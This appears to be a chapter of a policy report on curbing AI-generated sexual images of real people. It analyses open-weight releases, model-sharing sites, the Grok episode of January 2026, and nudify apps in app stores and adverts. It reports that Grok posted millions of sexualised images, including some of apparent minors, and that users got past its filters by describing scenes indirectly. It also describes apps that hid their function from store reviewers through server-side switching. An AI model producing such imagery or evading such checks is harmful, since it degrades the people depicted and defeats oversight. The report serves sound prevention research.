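A model that accepts only text can depict a celebrity whose face was in its training data, but it generally cannot depict a private person. Creţu and colleagues tested this on three child actors who became famous after the training data was collected, and the models could not depict them when given their names. To target a classmate or colleague, an offender therefore has to supply a photograph for a model to edit or several photographs to fine-tune a model. A developer that offers neither function protects most private people, whatever else its model can do.

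Few developers will go that far, because editing photographs is among the most useful things these models do. People use them to restore family pictures, change backgrounds and try on clothes. A developer could refuse only those edits that remove clothing or put an identifiable person in a sexual pose, but this depends on a filter that still works when people try to get past it, and Grok's did not before xAI restricted it. Developers face the same decision about fine-tuning, since some companies offer it as a paid service for models whose files they keep private. They could refuse to tune a model on photographs of one person without evidence of that person's consent. This would inconvenience some people who want pictures of themselves, though a live check of the customer's face might satisfy most of them.

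### Whether to release the weights

A model is open-weight when its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are published. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) note in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that once somebody has downloaded a model, no central authority can restrict its use. Measures that depend on the developer's servers, such as monitoring requests and suspending accounts, do not work on a downloaded copy.

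Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues judge that none of these was a substantial barrier. Offenders could ignore the licence and remove the filter. Within months, communities devoted to sexual images of real people had formed, with their own tools, guides and model variants.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the "celebrities" were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer study of about 2,000 variants that reproduce a real person's likeness, drawn from Civitai and Hugging Face, a much larger general model-sharing site, 96 per cent depicted women. Uploads jumped in August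 2024, when another company released a powerful new open-weight image model. By that December, 44 per cent of the new add-ons for it on Civitai were designed to depict identifiable people.

These are counts of tools, so they do not show how many abusive images people made with them. Uploaders had tagged only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and far fewer "nude". The tags probably understate sexual use, because the site banned sexual images of real people and an honest label could have led to the model's removal. The counts also leave out variants that people trained at home and never shared.

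Supply was fairly concentrated. Of the 2,804 accounts that uploaded variants, 1,397 uploaded only one each. The rest uploaded about 96 per cent of the total, including 975 models from a single user. Banning repeat uploaders would affect much of the supply, at least until they opened new accounts.

Video seems to be following the same path. Kamachee and colleagues took ten popular families of open-weight video models and compared each one's share of sexual material with its share of other material, on Civitai, an archive of its models and several Reddit forums. Four families were used disproportionately for sexual content, although this includes sexual content that depicts nobody real. The researchers then read what the ten developers had published about safeguards:

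- One mentioned filtering sexual content from the training data, and another said so by email.
- One described testing its model for sexual content, and another said by email that it had done so.
- None described staged release, or any training intended to suppress sexual content after the main training.
- None reported testing what its model would do after somebody fine-tuned it.
- Five had licences that prohibited sexual images of people without their consent.

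The licences seem to have made little difference. One of the four model families that people used disproportionately for sexual content had two sections on such content in its licence. The study's main claim, that company choices predictably shape misuse, is hard to test for video because the developers' reports don't mention other safeguards. Developers may have taken precautions without reporting them, and the search covered only reports in English. The claim rests mostly on the history of the image models.

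Developers have options between releasing a model's weights in full and withholding them. In a staged release, they first let people use the model through their own service, watch how it is misused, and publish the weights later. They can also try to make the weights resist tampering. Kamachee and colleagues describe a method that kept a model from relearning sexual content through 2,500 steps of fine-tuning but still let it learn harmless things. This is a modest obstacle, because Creţu and colleagues ran 5,000 steps on their own models in 16 minutes. The comparison is rough, since the set-ups differ.

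Withholding weights has real drawbacks. Researchers use open models to study safety, small firms and artists adapt them cheaply, and open models keep the technology from belonging to a handful of companies. Kamachee and colleagues accept all this and ask for precautions before release rather than a ban on powerful open models.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that one careful developer can still make a difference, even though capable models are already out and no one can recall them. They answer the opposing view, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, with research on online piracy. Removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, although determined people could still find copies. Many people who make sexual fakes are teenagers with little skill, so small obstacles should affect them too.

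The comparison with film piracy is weaker than it looks. A would-be pirate can buy the film instead, but image abuse has no legal substitute, so people who meet an obstacle might give up altogether or search harder. An obstacle that would stop a teenager from using a model directly also won't stop him from using a nudify site once the site's operator has overcome it. Precautions on new models probably help most by slowing the improvement of these tools. For example, most offenders could not make realistic sexual video of a private person until capable open-weight video models appeared.

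### What to log

A developer that keeps its model closed can tie each picture to an account and keep the request that produced it. OpenAI required DALL-E 2 users to register with a verified email address and suspended accounts for suspicious activity. Such logging could deter offenders much as Caller-ID deterred obscene phone calls, if users know about the logs and think the company can identify them. An email address is weak identification, and Creţu and colleagues note that offenders can open several accounts. Stronger identity checks would deter more offenders, but the company would then hold a record of every user's private requests alongside their name.

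A developer can also put a mark in each image that identifies it as AI-made and shows which model produced it. Kale and colleagues recommend this so that police can tell real victims from generated ones and developers can learn which models cause problems. Marks help the person depicted less, because even an obvious fake can be degrading, and Ding and Suresh note that many nudify tools already label their images. Users may also be able to fine-tune an open-weight model so that it stops adding the mark.

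### What model-sharing sites can do

Sharing sites act as controllers for models that developers have released and no longer control. A site can ban model variants that reproduce real people without consent, check uploads before publishing them, remove prohibited models it finds later, and close the accounts of repeat uploaders. It can also gate downloads by requiring users to log in and accept conditions first. Gating discourages casual visitors and leaves a record, but one person with access can still copy the file elsewhere.

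Hugging Face's written rules have been fairly strict. Hawkins and colleagues found that, around the end of 2024, the site prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. In September 2025 the policy still banned sexual content made without consent, and any sexual content involving minors. Civitai's rules in 2024 were looser. They prohibited showing real people in a suggestive context, but not models that could produce such pictures, so an uploader could comply with the wording by advertising his model with innocent examples. Civitai closed this gap in May 2025 by banning models of real people, under pressure from payment companies.

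The rules did not keep all of these models off the sites. After Civitai's ban, users archived more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face. The news site 404 Media found that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched the two sites for words that uploaders often use as code for this kind of abuse, and still found over 29,000 models. A suggestive name does not prove what a model does, so this number is only a rough indication of how many models need checking.

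Active enforcement seems to work better, even within the same company using the same staff and software. Civitai had signed up to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, and it reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery and removing another five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to make photorealistic images of minors, although it hosted tens of thousands of models of adult women at the time.

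Sites can share lists of the digital fingerprints of known abusive models and refuse any file that matches. Kale and colleagues point out that such a list catches only exact copies, so a slightly altered model gets through. Compiling the list is also unpleasant and legally risky, because some of the files circulate only on darknet sites devoted to child abuse.

In April 2025 Ding and Suresh found 7,200 projects by searching for "deepfake" on GitHub, where programmers share code. One well-known face-swapping project had a stated policy of zero tolerance for sexual use, but nothing in its software prevented it. Face-swapping code also has legitimate uses in film, so a project's stated purpose and the communities it links to are better grounds for removal than what the code can do.

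### Testing models for child abuse imagery

Developers usually check a safeguard by attacking it, which is called red teaming, and then fixing the weaknesses they find. In the United States they cannot lawfully do this for child abuse imagery, because deliberately generating it is a crime whatever the motive. Kale and colleagues, some of whom work for Thorn, report that developers either test with harmless stand-ins or avoid such tests entirely. American hotlines that receive reports are allowed to hold the material but not to generate it. The police are allowed to do both, but may lack the money or expertise to assess AI models. A developer can therefore promise, without having checked, that its model will not produce such images.

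Britain had the same obstacle. Developers could be criminally liable for making or possessing child abuse images even during safety tests (PublicTechnology, *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material*, 2025). In a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, the government conceded that developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed. In November 2025 ministers proposed letting "authorised testers", such as AI companies and child-protection charities, examine models before release. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another peer, the minister Hanson (2025) extends the plan to extreme pornography and to intimate images of adults made without consent.

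The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. It gives the Secretary of State power to make regulations that protect approved testers from prosecution. It also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning a program, file or service made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, but the offence was still not in force in August 2026. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), the images were already illegal but the fine-tuned models that produce them were not, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, had found a web page linking to models of 128 named victims.

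The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, since it targets people who optimise models for abuse. A sharing site is also not liable if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out. That is reasonable for a site with millions of files, but it gives the site no reason to search for abusive models.

A developer can learn more from testing a closed model than an open one, because trying to get abuse imagery out of a closed service closely resembles what an offender would have to do. For an open-weight model, testers would also have to fine-tune it as an offender might, and then test the result. Kale and colleagues warn that looking at this material can traumatise testers, which is a reason to use automatic checks where possible and to keep the number of testers small. The British change permits testing but does not require it,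 and some campaigners told the BBC that the government needed to do more (*UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*).

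## The Grok case: what happened when one company restricted its tool

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the Grok chatbot, ran it and owned X, the network where it posted its pictures. In most image abuse, three different companies control the model, the tool and the network. After a public outcry, xAI restricted Grok twice within a week in January 2026. Journalists and researchers were counting images and requests at the time, and their counts give some evidence, of uneven quality, about what such restrictions achieve.

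### Two weeks of public requests

Grok has its own account on X. A user could reply to a woman's photograph, tag that account and ask it to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. According to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December 2025. Two days later Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, about fourteen times as many.

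The Times journalists ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41 per cent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated that 65 per cent, or about three million, were sexualised. Its figure included men and children, and it classed any picture of someone in swimwear or underwear as sexual. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* points out that the group did not look at the requests, so some photographs may have been just as revealing before Grok altered them. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of over 23,000.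 Because the count is so small, the margin of sampling error alone is about a fifth in either direction.

Another widely circulated figure, about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, comes from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh and is an average over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. The Times estimate works out at over 8,000 an hour across all nine days. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that the other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour on the same day. That comparison covers only images that people could see online. Nobody counts the images that nudify tools give privately to their users, so Grok's share of all the images made is unknown.

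Much of Grok's attraction for offenders was that it replied in public. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a research group that audits technology platforms, analysed 50,000 requests and 20,000 images from around New Year. It found that 95 per cent of posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else's post, and that 83 per cent of the people asking appeared to be men. Women made up 81 per cent of the people whom Grok showed in minimal clothing. An offender who wanted to humiliate a woman could get the picture to her and her followers at once, under Grok's name instead of his.

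Other users could also watch and join in. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes threads in which the requests grew increasingly vulgar. Cornish and Clarke's list of techniques includes "discourage imitation", and for about ten days X did roughly the opposite. Musk's picture showed only himself, but by posting it he advertised the function to a huge audience and treated it as a joke. In Wortley's terms, the post was both a prompt and a permission. Because the new feature and Musk's post came two days apart, nobody can say how much each contributed to the surge.

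### A paywall, then a refusal

On 9 January users on X began getting replies from Grok that they needed a paid subscription to generate and edit images. (Conger and colleagues date the change to 8 January.) In situational terms, a paywall controls access to a facility. It also makes the tool more expensive to use and reduces anonymity, because subscribers normally leave payment details that could identify them.

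The second effect depends on subscribers expecting the company to act on what it knows, and X gave them little reason to. Paying users could still use Grok to undress people in images on command (Futurism, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) also reported that the separate Grok app still made pictures for non-subscribers, and Belanger's *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* (2026) found that free editing remained possible. Lawmakers and victims called the change insulting. A company that charges for a harmful function earns money from the people who use it, which weakens its interest in stopping them.

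Even so, Conger and colleagues found that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. This fits the idea that many of those involved were casual users whom a small cost or a moment's hesitation could deter. Sexual images may not have fallen by as much as the total, though, because the paywall also applied to people who wanted harmless pictures.

On 14 January X announced a stronger measure, under which Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Refusing these requests is a form of target hardening, which raises the effort for everyone and does not require the company to know who is asking. It also removed the audience, since there was no picture to post in the thread. Conger and colleagues found soon afterwards that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece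 swimsuits.

The refusal covered Grok's account on X, but Grok's own app and website still made sexual content in private. Little had changed for a man who wanted such pictures for himself, but one who wanted to humiliate someone now had to make the picture elsewhere, save it and post it from his own account, which is more work and easier to trace to him. So the measure probably did more to reduce public harassment than to reduce the making of images.

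### What the fall in requests can and cannot prove

The longest record of the episode comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. It found over 428,000 posted between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them from the end of December to 11 January. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March.

This pattern is what one would expect if the restrictions worked, since people tend to stop asking for something they cannot get. But the series counts requests, not images, and the two measures are very different after 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue thought that Grok had stopped producing what these users asked for. If so, most of the posts in February and March were failed attempts, and the number of abusive images on X may have fallen much faster than the number of requests. The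 15,000 requests in March also show that some people kept trying two months after the refusals began.

The search also seems to have missed most of the requests. The Times estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days is over four times the number of requests that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found in five months. Unless each request typically produced several pictures, most used wording that the search did not cover. The search may have caught a smaller share of requests as refusals gave users a reason to rephrase, so the real fall could be smaller than the recorded one.

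Waning publicity may also explain the fall in requests. The surge coincided with the peak of media attention. In the sample of posts that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue monitored, news coverage of synthetic intimate imagery rose from 3,307 posts in December to 18,510 in January. Press attention then fell over the same weeks as the requests, so if publicity was driving the surge, it might have faded without any restriction. Most of the requests came before 12 January, so the refusals of 14 January cannot explain why the surge ended, although they may help to explain why it did not return. The paywall and users' boredom are more plausible reasons for its end.

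A comparison group, such as similar requests to a chatbot whose owner changed nothing over the same weeks, would help to separate these explanations, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had none. Its visitor figures for nudify sites are averages over several months, so they don't show whether traffic there rose when Grok became less useful. The series therefore cannot show whether the total amount of abuse fell.

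AI Forensics has a better measure for one narrow question, because it looked at the images themselves. In its sample from around New Year, 53 per cent of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal clothing, and its update put the figure below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. A share is more informative than a count here, since a general loss of interest in Grok would reduce all kinds of image and leave the share about the same. The drop was also very fast, but these are only two snapshots, and the later one includes only images from people who could get past the paywall. The second snapshot also coincides with the announcement of the refusals, so X may have tightened the tool before saying so, or the paywall may have removed many of the people who asked for such images. Either way, the drop is fairly good evidence that the company's measures reduced the abuse on X itself.

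### Whether the safeguards held

Testers soon found gaps in the safeguards. Engadget's article *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that they stopped the more obvious requests but that users could still get around them. AI Forensics, working with WIRED, found that Grok's website and app produced far more explicit pictures than its account on X, including full nudity. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding Grok images of people who appeared to be minors, and it passed them to the French authorities.

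Old images also stayed up. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* recorded at the time that X had said it would remove posts showing nudity without the subject's consent, but in late March the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still open sexualised pictures that Grok had made in December. Refusing requests prevents new images but does not help the women whose pictures are already in circulation.

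In June WIRED reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, describes dozens of images and videos, some photorealistic, including material about the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some users got them by describing the scene indirectly. Some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked the company about it.

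Tests like these show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often, because journalists look for failures and report the ones they find. WIRED's dozens of examples are far fewer than the millions of images in January, but the two figures are not comparable because WIRED was not trying to count everything. Canada's privacy commissioner, who had broader access, was not reassured. The preliminary findings, which InternetUA also summarises, were that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in adequate protection from the start, and that there was as yet no evidence that the new limits worked.

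### Apple's threat and the regulators

Apple could put pressure on the part of the service that X's own measures had left open. In January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. In their letter, quoted in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, they argued that inaction would undermine the companies' claim that their stores are safer than direct downloads. Apple removed neither app, but it acted privately. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes Apple's later letter to the senators, which NBC News obtained. Apple had decided that X "had substantially resolved its violations" but that the Grok app had not. It rejected an update to Grok and warned that it could remove the app. Apple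 approved only a second submission, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

In the theory's terms, Apple acted as a place manager, and its threat at least led xAI to change the app. The threat could not extend to Grok's website, however, and WIRED's findings in June suggest that the changes were incomplete. Because Apple kept the threat secret, it could influence only xAI. A public warning might have led other developers to check their own apps, an effect the theory calls diffusion of benefits.

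Governments moved quickly at first. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok on 11 January, though Indonesia later lifted its ban. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a case the next day (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site.

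Ofcom's case has since narrowed. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, records that Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. The case could still cover X, where the company had already restricted Grok, but not the business behind the separate app. Ofcom then announced an audit for February and March, in which its staff would test X and Grok using their own accounts. In October it dropped the part about protecting children from pornography, after X fixed a fault in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. The part about illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material, remained open.

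The European Commission was also still investigating X in early December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that X should have assessed Grok because the chatbot was either part of X or closely connected to it, but that none of X's three annual reports did so. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle is advocating stricter enforcement, but leaving Grok out of the reports is a serious gap, because platforms are supposed to use these assessments to find such dangers before users do.

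In the United States, two Democratic state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). By then SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some of them about Grok. X introduced both of its restrictions long before any of these cases could produce a penalty. The bad publicity, the national bans, the prospect of fines and Apple's private warning all came within the same few weeks, so it is hard to tell which of them prompted the restrictions.

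## App stores, search results and adverts: making the tools harder to find

Apple's private threat over Grok concerned one famous app, but Apple and Google also decide how easily phone users can find hundreds of obscure tools. They review apps before listing them, rank them in search results, sell adverts for them and display their age ratings, and they can later remove an app or ban its developer. These decisions matter most for people like the pupil in the worked example, who would use whichever tool he found first.

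### Review before listing

Apple and Google check apps against written rules before publishing them. Google Play bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a joke. Until October 2026 Apple relied on a broader ban on offensive and pornographic material. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, tested apps from both stores by uploading pictures of AI-generated women and asking each app to undress them or put their faces on nude bodies. Its report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could produce pictures of nude or scantily clad women. Of these, 38 were in both stores.

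Many of the apps presented themselves as video makers, face-swap toys or dressing-up games. The Polish developer of one dressing-up app, which had over 10 million downloads, said he had never intended this use and soon released a fix for the Android version. If a developer can fix the problem that quickly once told about it, testing the app before listing would have been an easy way to find it.

Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, tested one type of app more systematically. They searched both stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps, of which only 155 worked and let the user supply both the face and the body. They tried four pairs of AI-generated images on each of the 155, using a man and a woman with light skin and a man and a woman with dark skin. Of these apps, 109 put all four faces on nude bodies, 30 refused every time, and 16 refused only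 some of the pairs. Eight of those 16 blocked the swap for both light-skinned people but allowed it for one of the two dark-skinned people.

None of the 155 store descriptions mentioned undressing people. Daffalla and colleagues also found no significant link between an app's safety and its popularity, terms of service or privacy policy. Some apps displayed a warning against explicit images and then generated one anyway. The study had only 30 safe apps to compare, so it could have missed a weak link. But a reviewer who reads an app's description without trying the app will miss most of the problem.

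The iPhone apps did worse, with 80 per cent failing on all four pairs against 59 per cent on Android. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that policy may explain the gap, because Google required apps with generative AI to block prohibited content and Apple then had no such rule. Google may also have removed more of the worst apps, since 27 of its listings had disappeared before the researchers could test them, compared with 16 of Apple's. Even so, most of the Android apps appear to have broken Google's rule.

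Among the apps whose privacy policies disclosed where they process faces, 81 used the developer's servers and 17 used the phone. Most of these developers could therefore add a filter without asking users to install anything, or remove one after the store had approved the app.

### Search results, adverts and age ratings inside the stores

In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* examined how people find these apps. Researchers entered seven search terms, including "nudify", in each store and tested the first ten results for each term. About 40 per cent of the apps tested in each store could digitally undress a woman (18 of 46 in Apple's and 20 of 49 in Google's). Both stores also suggested further searches as the researchers typed, which led to nine nudify apps in Apple's store and two in Google's. These suggestions are prompts in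 Wortley's sense, even for someone who was looking for something milder.

The stores were also selling adverts for the apps. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advert for an app that could undress people. In two searches, Google showed sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. This is a worse failure than failing to catch an app in review, because the store is paid to show users the app.

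In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps in both stores by searching for terms their promoters commonly use. By June the stores had cleaned up these searches, and the same terms returned none. That should help with casual users, who are likely to try the obvious word and give up. In the autumn both stores were blocking four of the most explicit search terms, but the Tech Transparency Project still found dozens of the apps, partly by searching for ordinary things such as photo editors. Both stores also showed it adverts for nudify apps.

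The autumn test, published in October as the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), was mainly about age ratings. Both stores base the rating largely on what developers say about their own apps. In April, 31 of the apps that could undress people had ratings suitable for minors. For the October report, the group set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two in each store, and switched on parental controls for one of each pair. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) gives the results for each account:

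| Store | Apps reached without parental controls | Apps reached with parental controls |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 61 | 24 |
| Google | 47 | 51 |

Apple's controls cut the number by more than half, while Google's made no useful difference. The researchers acted as a lenient parent, approving any app whose rating allowed it. A stricter parent might have refused some, but would have had little reason to refuse an app with an innocent name and a rating for 13-year-olds. The researchers also bought paid features with gift cards without alerting the parent's account, which Apple said should not have been possible. The test shows what a teenager could download, but nobody knows how many teenagers download these apps.

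Accurate age ratings would help keep these apps from pupils but would not stop adult offenders. Some developers responded to the January report by raising their apps' age ratings, which left the tools available to adults.

### Removal and bans on developers

Stores remove apps quickly when someone gives them a list. After the January report Apple removed 28 apps by its own count, and Google removed 31. After the April report Apple removed 15 and Google seven. In June both companies removed 43 apps flagged by Indicator, a news outlet that covers online deception. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Apple took down several more in July after legal action. By late September Apple had removed 25 of the apps listed for the October report, and Google had removed six. Stores presumably also remove some apps unprompted, which outsiders would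 not notice. But each new search found dozens more, which is not encouraging.

Removal stops new downloads, but the apps that Apple and Google removed in the autumn still worked on the group's test phones. People who already have an app can keep using it until the developer, or the company whose model it runs on, shuts off the service.

Scrutiny also changed some apps that stayed in the stores. Three apps that had made nude pictures in January no longer did so when the Tech Transparency Project retested them for its April report, though all three would still put a woman in a bikini. Stores have to test every app, even one that runs on a well-known model. Grok's own app would not undress women in the April tests, but a separate chat app in Apple's store, which used Grok to make its pictures, produced a topless image. Its developer said he had not known this was possible and had tightened the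 settings.

Banning a developer should deter more than removing one app, because the developer can lose every other app on the account too. Apple says it removes developers who add nudify features after review. But a banned developer may be able to return under another company's name, and these investigations counted removed apps but not banned developers, so how well bans work is unknown.

### Why the three counts differ so much

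Each Tech Transparency Project report gave total downloads and revenue, based on estimates from the analytics firm AppMagic. Across the reports, these totals seem to rise very sharply between April and October.

| Report | How the group found the apps | Apps | Downloads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Explicit search terms, plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC; free features only | 64 (55 + 47, less 38 in both stores) | 705 million | $117 million |
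| April 2026 | Seven search terms, first ten results; free features only | 38 in the main searches, counting each store separately | 483 million | $122 million |
| October 2026 | Fourteen terms, many of them neutral, first 15 results; some paid features | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The October list had roughly twice as many apps as the January list, but almost eight times the downloads and 33 times the revenue. The average app had about 11 million downloads and $1.8 million in revenue on the January list, and about 41 million and $29 million on the October list. Small nudify apps did not grow that much in nine months, so the October list must include some very popular apps. The most likely explanation is that neutral searches, such as the one for photo editors, brought in general-purpose tools that people mostly use for other things.

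Other evidence supports this. Apple objected to the group's use of the nudify label for some editing apps, according to EconoTimes. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) gives Grok as an example of the apps behind the October total, although the April count had left it out because it refused the requests. Dedicated tools also seem to earn much less. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used* estimated that the ten highest-grossing unsafe face-swap apps still in Apple's store in late May had together made about $186,000 in a month.

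The group used the same definition of a nudify app in January, when it also counted apps that could only put a woman in a bikini. It did not say how many of the 135 apps could produce full nudity, and the download totals include people who used the apps only to brighten a holiday photograph. The $3.9 billion therefore does not measure the size of the nudify trade. Sherman, of the women's rights group UltraViolet, wrongly describes it as revenue that Apple and Google made. It is the apps' revenue, and the stores take up to 30 per cent of in-app purchases. If $3.9 billion is what customers paid, the stores' share was at most about $1.2 billion, for all uses of those apps.

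The download and revenue figures are weak evidence of how much abuse took place. The counts of apps are more useful, because they show how many tools would produce a sexual image for a tester who used no special techniques.

### Apple's new rule and the apps that hid what they did

On 16 October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment, Apple changed its review rules to prohibit apps that generate intimate imagery without consent. According to EconoTimes, the new rules require apps to prevent such images and remove them. Apple also tightened its rule against hidden or undocumented features. The ban closes the gap that Daffalla and colleagues criticised in May, since a face-swap app with no filter now breaks the rules however innocent its description is. Google's experience suggests that the ban will achieve little unless somebody tests the apps.

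About two weeks later WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 linked apps and websites built to pass review (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*). The apps claimed to be language tutors, workout coaches or pet photo editors, and they looked normal when opened. In the background, each app contacted a server that determined whether the user would see the harmless version or a deepfake generator. Investigators could not work out all the criteria, but how the user had arrived seemed to matter. They traced the network to developers in China and a company in Hong Kong.

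Apple said that the apps complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers later changed the website each app drew its content from. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps. The figure of 400 also includes websites and apps in Google's store.

Apple's account means that stores need to check an app's behaviour after listing as well as before. If the server chooses a version for each user, repeating the original review will not be enough, because the reviewer would see the harmless version again. The store has to test repeatedly, from accounts and phones that look like those of ordinary users. If a disguised app showed its real function to one ordinary-looking user in five (an invented figure), one test would catch it 20 per cent of the time, and ten independent tests would catch it 89 per cent of the time (1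 − 0.8¹⁰).

Daffalla and colleagues recommend that stores regularly test a sample of all apps that generate or edit images, since the paperwork does not show which are unsafe. Three researchers tested 155 apps by hand, so Apple and Google should be able to afford it. The law may be a bigger obstacle, because testers have to upload or create nude images. The researchers used AI-generated nudes and want lawmakers to protect people who do such tests in good faith, much as Britain has now provided for tests involving child abuse imagery.

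An app's adverts elsewhere may reveal more than its store listing, because a developer who hides a sexual function from reviewers still has to show it to customers. Many face-swap developers advertise sexual uses on pornographic websites and social media while keeping their store descriptions tame, according to Indicator. Apple said that the disguised apps had run pornographic adverts on another platform. A store could search public advert archives for links to its own listings and test those apps first.

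### Meta's adverts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, prohibits adverts for nudify tools. In June 2025 it sued a Hong Kong company that had kept advertising such apps on its platforms although Meta repeatedly removed the adverts. Meta asked a Hong Kong court to stop the company from advertising the apps on those platforms. A lawsuit can also make advertising riskier for other advertisers, if they believe they might be sued too.

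The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that advertisers had posted the same nudify advert to British users over 600 times between April and July 2025. They used sets of pages with the same wording and stock or AI-generated profile pictures. Meta removed some of these adverts, but others seem to have run for months. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* identified at least 4,431 adverts in the weeks after 4 December 2025, which led to 13 websites and six apps. Some of these services appeared to be scams that did not produce the promised pictures, so the number of adverts overstates the number of working tools.

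*This is the AI men actually use* reports a Tech Transparency Project finding that Meta failed to detect 332 adverts containing child sexual abuse material in 2026, most of them for AI apps made in China. The group matched several of the images to photographs of real children. Because the adverts themselves contained the images, the advertising platform was distributing them, and the harm did not depend on anyone visiting a nudify site.

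The audits used different methods, and none counted adverts the same way before and after the lawsuit, so they show that thousands still got through but not whether the number fell. Suing advertisers one at a time is slow when each can open new pages in a few minutes. Meta might do better to put pressure on the agencies that place adverts for many clients. In July 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported that thousands of nudify adverts carried the name of one of Meta's main advertising partners in China. Meta can set conditions for a partner like that, which has a lot of business to lose.

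Banning paid adverts would not affect other kinds of promotion on social media. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue cites a Graphika finding that about 45,000 X accounts, very probably automated, had promoted a single nudify service since April 2025. The institute also found TikTok users who recommended tools in exchange for free credits.

### Search engines

Search engines are mostly used to find these tools by people who already have the idea of using them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched for nudify apps on Google, Bing and Yahoo, and found links to the tools on the first page of results each time. Many of the top results were articles that listed and recommended tools, some of them on websites about unrelated subjects, including one about crochet.

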